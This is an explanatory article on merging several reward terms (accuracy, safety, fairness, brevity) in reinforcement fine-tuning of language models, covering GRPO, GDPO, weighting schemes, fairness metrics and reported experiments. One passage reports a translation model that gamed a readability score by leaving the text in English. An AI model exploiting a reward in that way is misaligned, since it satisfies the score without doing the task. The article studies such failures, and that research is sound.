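# Combining accuracy, safety and fairness in one reward when fine-tuning language models

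## How several objectives become one reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and, usually, to imitate some examples of good answers. In this stage the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers tend to want the same model to answer correctly, avoid helping with crimes, and serve women and men equally well. Each of these aims is an objective, and the number that represents it in the reward is a reward term. The training algorithm uses only one number per answer, so developers have to combine the terms into a total, which can rise even when one of the terms falls.

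### One step of training

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on these methods, lays out the loop. It starts with a prompt from the training set. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, produces answers; each sampled answer is a rollout. A checker or another model scores the rollouts. An optimizer then shifts the policy's parameters by a rule of this shape:

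change in parameters ∝ advantage × (direction that makes this answer more likely)

The advantage measures how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. Training makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its comparison from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

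Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times and gets it right twice, for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With only one right answer the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43; the right answer would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success pushes harder than a common one. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (These figures divide by four inside the standard deviation. Some software divides by three, which makes the advantages a little smaller.)

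A further element holds the policy back. Training that chases a score too hard tends to find answers that score well and are bad, so developers charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The full goal is then to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

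where β sets how steep the charge is. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question, and its model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, went from 46.8% to 51.7%. For a developer with several objectives the KL penalty has a second use. It is the one part of the formula that protects qualities nobody scored. It protects them bluntly, though, since it resists useful changes along with harmful ones.

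### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of a score is an answer checker, a short program that compares the model's answer with a known one or tests it against a rule. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored mathematics answers on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using rules that each returned 0 or 1. The scores for different objectives can also have different ranges. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call outside software tools, using a score of 0 or 1 for correct format and a score from −3 to 3 for correct calls.

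Many objectives have no such rule. For these, developers train a reward model: people compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula ties scores to choices by

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so that equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Only differences enter the formula. The scores have no natural zero, and there is no obvious sense in which a point from a reward model is worth a point from an answer checker, which makes any weight between the two somewhat arbitrary from the start.

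The newest source is an AI judge, a language model that grades an answer against a written rubric. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used one at OpenAI to evaluate finished models. It marked each answer safe or unsafe under the relevant policy and rated helpfulness from 1 to 4. Judges can also be used in training. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compared answers against written principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. Judges are cheap and can run continuously, but Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, point to evidence that they reproduce human prejudices, including ones about gender, which is a problem if the judge is meant to score fairness.

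### From one reward model to many terms

In 2022 developers usually used a single reward model for every objective, and two companies reported problems with this. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on rankings by about 40 contractors to make InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people much preferred the new model's answers but that it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this an "alignment tax" and reported that mixing some of the original training text into the fine-tuning reduced it more effectively than a stronger KL penalty. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human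 Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one of the two did far worse than chance on the other. The conflict was smaller in larger models. Making the weight on harmlessness ten times larger reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest reward model and 1.5% in their largest. The training also lowered small models' scores on general ability, while the two largest models matched or beat their old scores. Since then developers have increasingly scored each objective separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and OpenAI's training for GPT-5 also scored the two separately. By 2026, training methods built for several reward terms were being used in work as varied as turning music files into programs (*Decomposer*, 2026) and answering questions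 by web-style search (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026). However, Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, analysed 47 methods and judged that single-objective training still dominated practice.

### Five ways to combine the terms

A bold answer to a risky question might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a guarded answer might score 0.5 on both. The way the developer combines these scores determines which answer training favours.

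The usual choice is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The coefficients are the nominal weights. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 each for conciseness and clarity in their accuracy-focused setting. With equal weights, the bold answer earns 0.55 and the guarded one 0.50, so training favours the bold answer. In a weighted sum, a tenth of a point of safety is always worth the same amount of helpfulness, whether the answer is nearly harmless or very dangerous, and few people would accept the same trade-off in both cases.

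A product changes the rate as the scores change:

R = r₁ × r₂

Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The bold answer now gets a reward of 0.10 and the guarded one 0.25. If either score is zero, the reward is zero, however high the other score is. Exponents can serve as weights, as in r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂. The scores must not be negative, because multiplying two negative scores would give a positive reward to an answer that did badly on both. The tool-calling score, which runs from −3 to 3, would therefore need rescaling before it could be used in a product.

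In a conditioned reward, one term pays only if another has reached a set level t:

r₁ counts in full if r₂ ≥ t, and counts as 0 otherwise

Liu and colleagues propose this form for cases where one objective is much easier than another. For example, a developer can reward brevity only when the answer is correct, so that the model can't earn the brevity reward with short wrong answers. In the risky-question example, if helpfulness counts only when the safety score is at least 0.5 and the two are then added, the bold answer earns 0.1 and the guarded one 1.0. This form works poorly when the policy almost never reaches the required level, because the conditioned term is then nearly always zero and provides almost no training signal.

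A developer can also leave one objective out of the sum and set a limit on it:

maximize average r, subject to average c ≤ τ

Here c is a cost, such as harmfulness, and τ is its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the same problem with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward. The standard way to solve it is to maximize r − λ(c − τ) while raising the multiplier λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. This is in effect a weighted sum whose weight changes during training, so the developer chooses a tolerable level of harm instead of a fixed weight. Safe RLHF uses this method. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still give some quite harmful answers if enough of the others are very safe.

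The last method deals with groups of people who want different things. It maximizes the result for whichever group is worst served:

maximize over policies the minimum over groups u of average r_u

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward model for each group and, at every step, update the policy on the reward of the group with the lowest value. They do this because a single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons learns the average preference, with each group weighted by its share of the data rather than by deliberate choice. With two groups of equal size, their single reward model predicted one group's preferences with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority but 42%, worse than chance, for the minority.

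A policy trained on that lopsided reward model beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. The worst-group policy did so in 57.5% and 60%. The direction of the result is believable, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 stood in for both the annotators and the final judges. The method also assumes that scores from different reward models can be compared to find the worst-off group, which is doubtful because those scores have no common zero.

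### The Pareto front and its dents

When objectives conflict, there is usually no single best outcome. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Any outcome off the front can be ruled out, because some other outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Choosing among the outcomes on the front requires deciding how much each objective matters.

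It may seem that a developer could reach any point on the front by finding the right weights. Lu and colleagues stress that this is false, and three possible outcomes of a training run are enough to see why:

1. accuracy 0.9, fairness 0.2
2. accuracy 0.5, fairness 0.5
3. accuracy 0.2, fairness 0.9

None of these outcomes beats another on both scores, so all three are on the front. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on fairness. Outcome 1 then has a reward of 0.2 + 0.7w, outcome 3 has 0.9 − 0.7w, and outcome 2 has 0.5 for any w. At w = 0.5, outcomes 1 and 3 both have a reward of 0.55. Raising w increases outcome 1's reward and lowering w increases outcome 3's, so one of them always has at least 0.55 and outcome 2 never wins. The straight line between outcomes 1 and 3 passes through (0.55, 0.55), and outcome 2 lies below it, in a dent in the front. If outcome 2 had scored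 0.6 on both objectives, it would have been above the line and would have had the highest reward for any w between about 0.43 and 0.57.

Other ways of combining terms can select outcomes in the dent. Multiplying the terms gives 0.18, 0.25 and 0.18, so maximizing the product selects outcome 2. Maximizing accuracy while requiring fairness of at least 0.4 also selects outcome 2.

How often real training runs have dented fronts is less clear. Lu and colleagues argue that dents are likely because the path from a network's parameters to its scores is so irregular. But a language model's answers are already somewhat random, and a model that behaved like outcome 1 half the time and like outcome 3 the other half would average 0.55 on both scores, which would remove the dent. The argument from dents therefore applies when training fails to find such a mixture, or when nobody would accept it, for example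 because the model would treat people fairly only half the time despite its good averages.

### What "fair" can mean

"Fairness" needs a definition before anyone can score it. Most definitions pick some rate q, compute it for each group, and look at the largest difference. Choi and colleagues write the requirement as

|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j

where τ is the tolerance. The difference is the group gap, and the definitions disagree about which rate should be equal. They come from work on yes-or-no decisions, so for a language model somebody must first say what counts as a "yes". Suppose a model reads patients' notes and flags those it takes to be ill:

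| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Actually ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 10 | 16 |

Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group. Here it flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 18 points.

Equal opportunity holds when the model catches the same share of ill patients in each group. It catches 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B, or 80% in each, so equal opportunity holds. Equalized odds also requires the same false-alarm rate among healthy patients in each group. The model wrongly flags 10 of 50 healthy patients in group A and 16 of 80 in group B, or 20% in each, so equalized odds holds as well. If it had wrongly flagged only 8 patients in group B, equal opportunity would still hold, but equalized odds would fail because the false-alarm rates would be 20% and 10%.

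Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in both groups. In group A, 40 of the 50 flagged patients are ill (80%), and in group B, 16 of 32 are (50%), a gap of 30 percentage points.

Developers of diagnostic models often report the gap between groups in accuracy or in F1, the harmonic mean of the share of ill patients the model flags and the share of its flags that are correct. Here the model is right for 80 of 100 patients in each group, so accuracy is 80% for both. F1 is 0.80 for group A and 0.62 for group B. The same model therefore has no accuracy gap but an F1 gap of about 18 points, so a claim that a method "reduced the gap" is unclear unless it names the metric.

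Counterfactual fairness usually means that the decision about an individual would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that does not depend on the group unchanged. A rough test for language models is to rewrite the prompt so that the person's group changes. If changing "he" to "she" in 100 sets of notes alters the model's decision in 8 of them, the flip rate is 8%. If four of those flips go in each direction, the share flagged stays the same, and a demographic parity check would not detect any of them. Choi and colleagues instead use the term for equal rates between groups within each band of a permitted attribute such as age. If the model flags 30% of both sexes under 40, and 60% of men and 50% of women over 40, their measure gives a gap of 10 percentage points.

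These definitions conflict when groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share who really are ill. Write p for the base rate, T for the share of ill people the model catches, and F for the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = F + (T − F)p

share of flags that are right = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

Equalized odds makes T and F the same in both groups. If p differs, the share flagged can be equal only when T = F, meaning the model does no better than guessing. The share of flags that are correct can be equal only when F = 0, meaning there are no false alarms. So when p differs, a useful but imperfect model cannot satisfy equalized odds together with either demographic parity or predictive parity. In the example, if the catch rates are equal, predictive parity requires the model to wrongly flag 4 of group B's 80 healthy patients (5%), compared with 20% in group A.

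More training can't solve this, so someone has to choose a fairness criterion. The right choice probably depends on the task. Demographic parity is sensible for something like the warmth of reference letters, but it is a strange aim for diagnosis if illness rates truly differ between groups.

A gap between patient groups is also hard to use in the training step described above, because it is a property of many answers, while each reward is given to a single answer. GRPO makes this harder because all the rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so they usually concern the same patient. Suppose a developer adds the same bonus to the reward for every answer about women, or doubles the reward for all of them. Subtracting the mean cancels the bonus and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so the advantages don't change.

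### Three forms of under-weighting

An objective is under-weighted when it has too little influence on what the model learns. The obvious cause is a low nominal weight, such as 0.05 for fairness and 0.95 for accuracy, which anyone can see in the settings.

A low effective weight is harder to see. A term's effective weight is its actual influence on the updates, which depends on how much the term varies among the rollouts. For example, the four mathematics answers from earlier have accuracy scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If their safety scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and each term has a nominal weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.95, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40, and the advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Going from a right answer to a wrong one lowers the advantage by about 2.0, while going from the safer answer to the less safe one lowers it by 0.2. Accuracy has ten times the influence of safety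 despite equal nominal weights, because its standard deviation is ten times as large. *Decomposer* makes the general point that high-variance terms can dominate a sum whatever the designer intended.

This is sometimes harmless. If 0.8 and 0.9 describe nearly the same degree of safety, the difference should have little influence. But if 0.8 marks an answer that a careful reader would call dangerous, the safety term is badly under-weighted, and you can't tell which is true from the scores alone. If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same safety score, the safety term has no influence at any weight. That is fine when every answer is safe, but it also happens when every answer fails, which is when the signal matters most. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in practice, where raising a nominal weight did not always produce the intended behaviour.

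An objective can also have no reward term at all. InstructGPT's reward model scored responses according to labellers' preferences and had no term for translation or reading comprehension, so only the KL penalty protected those skills until OpenAI mixed the old training text back in. The reward also had no separate term for equal treatment, and Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. Performance on an objective can still improve without a term. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, yet their larger models became more truthful on a standard test, presumably because the instructions to labellers had suggested that lying is not helpful. But the training logs don't show whether performance on such an objective has improved or declined, so developers can find out only by testing for it separately.

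## Accuracy and answer length: when changing the weights changes little

Models that reason step by step write long answers, which take more computing time, so developers often add a reward for brevity to the one for accuracy. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that when they did this for competition mathematics, the models' answers became short almost immediately, and accuracy fell as they shortened. The answers stayed short even when the team halved the weight on brevity. The team tried to fix this in two ways, by changing how GRPO computes advantages, which they named GDPO, and by changing the reward itself.

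### What GRPO loses by adding first

Take the smallest possible case. The policy writes two rollouts for a prompt, and two reward terms each pay 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO adds the weighted terms into a total R and then normalizes it:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 (dividing by one less than the number of rollouts), which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives the same advantages. A rollout that meets both objectives therefore gets no more credit than a rollout that meets one.

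GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each term within the group and adds afterwards:

Aₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Aᵢ = w₁A₁ᵢ + … + wₙAₙᵢ

When the totals are 0 and 1, one term is the same for both rollouts and contributes nothing, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both terms contribute ±0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. A last step normalizes these advantages over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, so that they don't grow as developers add terms. Some runs without this step failed to converge.

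However, GDPO recovers less than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts that all total 1, because the first two meet only the first objective and the third meets only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, although they write that it would not, because the scores (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same spread and cancel exactly after normalization. GDPO can break a tie only when the terms have different spreads. Suppose that, of four rollouts, one is right but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. The first three tie under GRPO. Under GDPO the right answer gets +0.73 and the short wrong ones get +0.42 (using the population standard deviation), because being right was the rarer success.

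### Effective weight

Four months before GDPO, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed the same separate normalization without the batch step. Their concern was that terms with a large spread drown out the others, as accuracy did safety in the earlier example of four mathematics answers. GRPO divides every term by the same std(R), so only the nominal weight and the term's own spread set its relative influence:

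effective weight of term k ∝ wₖ × std(rₖ)

Ichihara and colleagues prove a version of this for very large groups. If the terms vary independently, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals the term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. If the terms rise and fall together, the formula must be corrected for their covariance.

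They also showed this effect in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model used no Japanese characters and just rephrased the English, which scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalization, accuracy was 0.66 and readability 0.69. In 69% of comparisons, an AI judge preferred those translations to the untrained model's, compared with 36% for GRPO's.

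For a reward term that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rollouts that score 1. It is 0.5 when half of them do, 0.22 when 95% do, and zero when all or none do. The term's effective weight therefore drifts during training even though its nominal weight is fixed. Separate normalization removes most of this drift by giving each term a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt where it varies, but it has no effect where the term doesn't vary.

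### Brevity first, accuracy later

The mathematics experiment used two small versions of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. One reward term gave 1 point for a correct final answer, and the other gave 1 point for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

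Staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy dipped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's accuracy began to fall again and its longest answers grew, although its average length reward stayed almost perfect.

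Training reduced accuracy most clearly on AIME, a hard American school competition. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 55.4% of AIME questions correctly, and 85.6% of its answers ran over 4,000 tokens. After training with GRPO, 50.2% of its answers were correct and 2.1% ran over that length. With GDPO, the figures were 53.1% and 0.2%. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training with either method than before. On easier tests, the models' answers often became shorter while accuracy held steady or even improved.

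A developer who disliked this trade would naturally lower the weight on brevity. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on accuracy at 1 and tried four weights on brevity with the 7-billion-parameter model. These are the AIME results:

| Weight on brevity | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-length | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
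| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Cutting it to 0.25 had a visible effect, but more than 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. GRPO's accuracy rose slightly as the weight fell.

### Why half the weight bought so little

Liu and colleagues explain the result by difficulty: if one objective is much easier, the model tends to maximize it whatever the weights. A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that a long answer to some question would be right with probability p_long and a short one with probability p_short, and let w be the weight on brevity. The long answer earns p_long on average and the short one earns p_short + w, so writing at length pays only if

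p_long − p_short > w

When the length penalty has a weight of 1, a longer answer never increases the expected reward. At 0.5, it does so only on questions where the extra length raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and there are probably few of those. The best behaviour is therefore almost the same for all weights from 0.5 to 1. At 0.25, the required gain falls to 25 points, and some questions meet it.

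This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which further reduces the effect of the nominal weight. If all four rollouts for a prompt are wrong, two of them short and two long, their total rewards are w, w, 0 and 0, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for every w above zero. A weight of 0.25 then favours short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO preserves more of the weight's effect here because its final division uses the spread of the whole batch.

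Other researchers have reported the same effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) concludes that, under this kind of normalization, the danger from an added reward signal depends on its variance within the group, regardless of its size. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning. When every rollout is correct, the rewards differ only slightly, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those differences into full-size advantages, so the model is trained to shorten its reasoning instead of solving harder problems. The paper avoids this by subtracting the mean without dividing, but that does not work in every setting. When Liu and colleagues skipped the division in a tool-calling experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model got the required output format right in 0% of test answers, compared with 76%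 for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO, averaged over five runs.

The secondary objective can also be the harder one to learn. In a tool-calling run in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the score for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the score for format stayed near zero until then. A developer may have to watch the training curves to find out which objective is easier.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

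The second remedy was a conditioned reward, in which the length term paid 1 only if the answer was within 4,000 tokens and also correct. A long correct answer then earned 1 and a short correct one 1 + w, so writing at length pays if

p_long > (1 + w) × p_short

At a weight of 1, the conditioned reward favours a long answer whenever it more than doubles the chance of being right. If a hard problem has a 5% chance of success with a short answer and 15% with a long one, the conditioned reward favours the long answer at all four weights. The original length reward favours the short one at all four, because the long answer raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points. On easy problems, where short answers usually succeed, the conditioned reward still favours short answers.

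The results fit this account. With GDPO at a weight of 1, the conditioned reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH problems, only 1.4% of answers were over-length. Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME and 85.6% of its answers were over-length, so training removed most of the long answers with no apparent loss of accuracy. With GRPO, the conditioned reward raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and over-length answers from 2.1% to 29.2%, so both final figures were worse than with GDPO.

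Changing the weight also had more effect once the reward was conditioned. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-length answers on AIME rose from 29.2% to 51.2% under GRPO and from 12.3% to 32.8% under GDPO. But the effect was still far from smooth. Under GDPO, almost all of the increase came in the first step, from 1 to 0.75, and accuracy was 57.7% at both 1 and 0.25.

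With the conditioned reward, GDPO's clearer advantage over GRPO was in keeping answers short at the same accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics tests, GDPO was right 70.4% of the time at a weight of 1. GRPO was right 68.3% of the time at that weight and matched GDPO's 70.4% at a weight of 0.5, but its answers ran long more often, 17.1% of the time against 4.9%. A developer who cared only about accuracy could have kept GRPO, conditioned the reward and retuned the weight.

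The accuracy differences on AIME should be read with some caution. The 2024 edition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the 2.3-point lead over the untrained model is less than one problem. Sampling sixteen answers per problem reduces the noise from sampling, but the set of problems is still small, and the mathematics results don't include the spread over repeated training runs. The fall in over-length answers is far too large for such noise to explain. Part of it may come from the accuracy reward rather than the length term, because training cut every answer off at 8,000 tokens, and a model that had not finished by then could hardly earn the accuracy reward.

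These experiments are also far from testing the objectives that worry people most. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and short programs could check every objective. A further experiment on coding added a third term, for programs that run without errors. Models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, with fewer errors and fewer over-length answers. Liu and colleagues mention safety and gender bias among the preferences that developers want to train for, but they tested neither. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) objects that when safety is one of five GDPO terms, an unsafe rollout can still receive a positive advantage. Conditioning one term on another also requires a reliable check for the term that comes first, which exists for correctness in mathematics. *Decomposer* checks whether its music programs run, and turns both the accuracy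 and the readability terms into a penalty if they fail. A suitable check for fairness is less obvious.

### Later tests of GDPO

Other groups have since used GDPO with rewards that are less clear-cut than a length limit. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple trained models to caption images using three continuous scores from AI judges, for correctness, coverage and language (*BalCapRLa*, 2026). They report better results with GDPO's normalization than with GRPO. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues found that GDPO raised accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2% over GRPO (*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026).

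Three comparisons come from groups proposing methods of their own. He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling task with a newer version of the test. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models on seven reward terms. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, returned to mathematics with a length reward. Average accuracy was as follows:

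| Test | Parameters | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 7 billion | 33.2% | 42.6% |

As expected, each group's own method beat both. GDPO has a large lead only on the task most like the original experiment. On the other tasks the two methods are close, and GDPO sometimes does worse.

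In the test where GDPO had its large lead, it still lowered accuracy by 5 points from the untrained model's 47.8%. The average answer shrank from 2,212 tokens to 487. The length reward reached zero only at 2,048 tokens, so training had kept shortening answers that were already short.

Separate normalization may be part of the reason, because it magnifies the remaining variation in a nearly constant term. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts are short and half are right. In a plain sum with equal weights, being long lowers the reward as much as being wrong. GDPO gives the one long answer −3.87 for length and the others +0.26, a difference of about 4.1. The difference between right and wrong is only 2, so GDPO penalizes being long about twice as much as being wrong. This would help to explain why GDPO enforced the length limit so strictly in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

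In that example the small variation reflects a real breach of the limit, but with a continuous score it may be noise. He and colleagues give an example with four rollouts, which one can reproduce with scores of 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on an objective the model has nearly mastered and 1, 0, 0 and 0 on one it is still learning. A plain sum ranks the first rollout far ahead. GDPO turns the differences of 0.05 into advantages of ±1.41, so the first rollout gets −1.41 + 1.73 = 0.32 and the second gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83. Training then favours the second rollout because of a difference that may be noise in the judge's scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) has a related result for GRPO with a single reward: the lower bound on the noise in an update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

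The small number that software adds to the denominator steadies a term that is exactly constant, because zero divided by a small number is zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that it also steadies a nearly constant term, but in the example above the standard deviation is 0.035, so adding, say, one millionth would have almost no effect. A developer could add a much larger number, but would then have to decide which differences are too small to matter.

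Wang and colleagues keep the separate normalization and shrink a term's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. On the same mathematics tests, this raised average accuracy to 49.9%, with answers of 856 tokens. The method helps when the model has mastered an objective, but a safety score stuck at a low value would keep its full weight, and so would the noise in that score.

The most negative results are in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated logs from training runs in which four variants of separate normalization failed. It recommends counting secondary reward terms only when the answer is correct, much as the conditioned length reward does. The logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. They expand the acronym differently, so the method may not be quite the same, and one of the four runs ended because the machine ran out of memory.

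## Nine weighting methods compared: why one objective falls while the total rises

When a brevity reward lowers accuracy, a developer can reduce its weight by hand, as Liu and colleagues did, or use an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of setting the weights. In most of their mathematics runs, accuracy rose and then fell while another objective kept improving. They call this cross-objective interference and derive a formula for how a single update changes each objective.

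### What one update does to each objective

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y. Each answer has a combined score s(y). Lu and Jiang model an update as the new set of probabilities that maximizes

average score − (1/η) × KL(new policy ‖ current policy)

where η is the step size. The charge here is for moving away from the current policy, whereas the usual KL penalty is for moving away from the starting model. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

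p⁺(y) = p(y) × e^(ηs(y)) / (average of e^(ηs))

For a small step, e^(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, which gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the average score. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely.

Now take any objective, with score r(y). Its new average is the sum of p⁺(y) × r(y) over all answers. Subtracting the old average leaves

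change in average r ≈ η × [average of (r × s) − (average of r) × (average of s)] = η × Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on the objective. So an objective rises if the answers that training favours are better than average on it, and falls if they are worse. With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Lu and Jiang show that the law still holds in GRPO, which limits how far an update can move an answer's probability, as long as the limit removes little of the update.

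The same rule applies to the combined score. Its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so a small update of this kind cannot lower the combined score, even if individual objectives fall.

Evolutionary biologists know this identity as the Price equation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) writes the change in a population's average trait as the sum of two terms. The first is the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness, and the second accounts for changes in the trait from parent to offspring. An answer keeps its score when its probability changes, so the second term is zero here. With e^(ηs) as the fitness, the equation holds exactly for steps of any size. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) starts from the same equation to describe learning algorithms in general.

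### A fairness score that falls under equal weights

Suppose that, among a policy's answers, accuracy has a variance of 0.09, fairness has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is −0.02, so the more accurate answers tend to be less fair. The developer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of w. The covariance of each objective with the total is then

Cov(accuracy, s) = 0.09 − 0.02w

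Cov(fairness, s) = −0.02 + 0.01w

Accuracy rises only if w is below 4.5, and fairness rises only if w is above 2. The changes from one small update, in units of η, are:

| Weight on fairness | Accuracy | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| 1 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| 5 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.14 |

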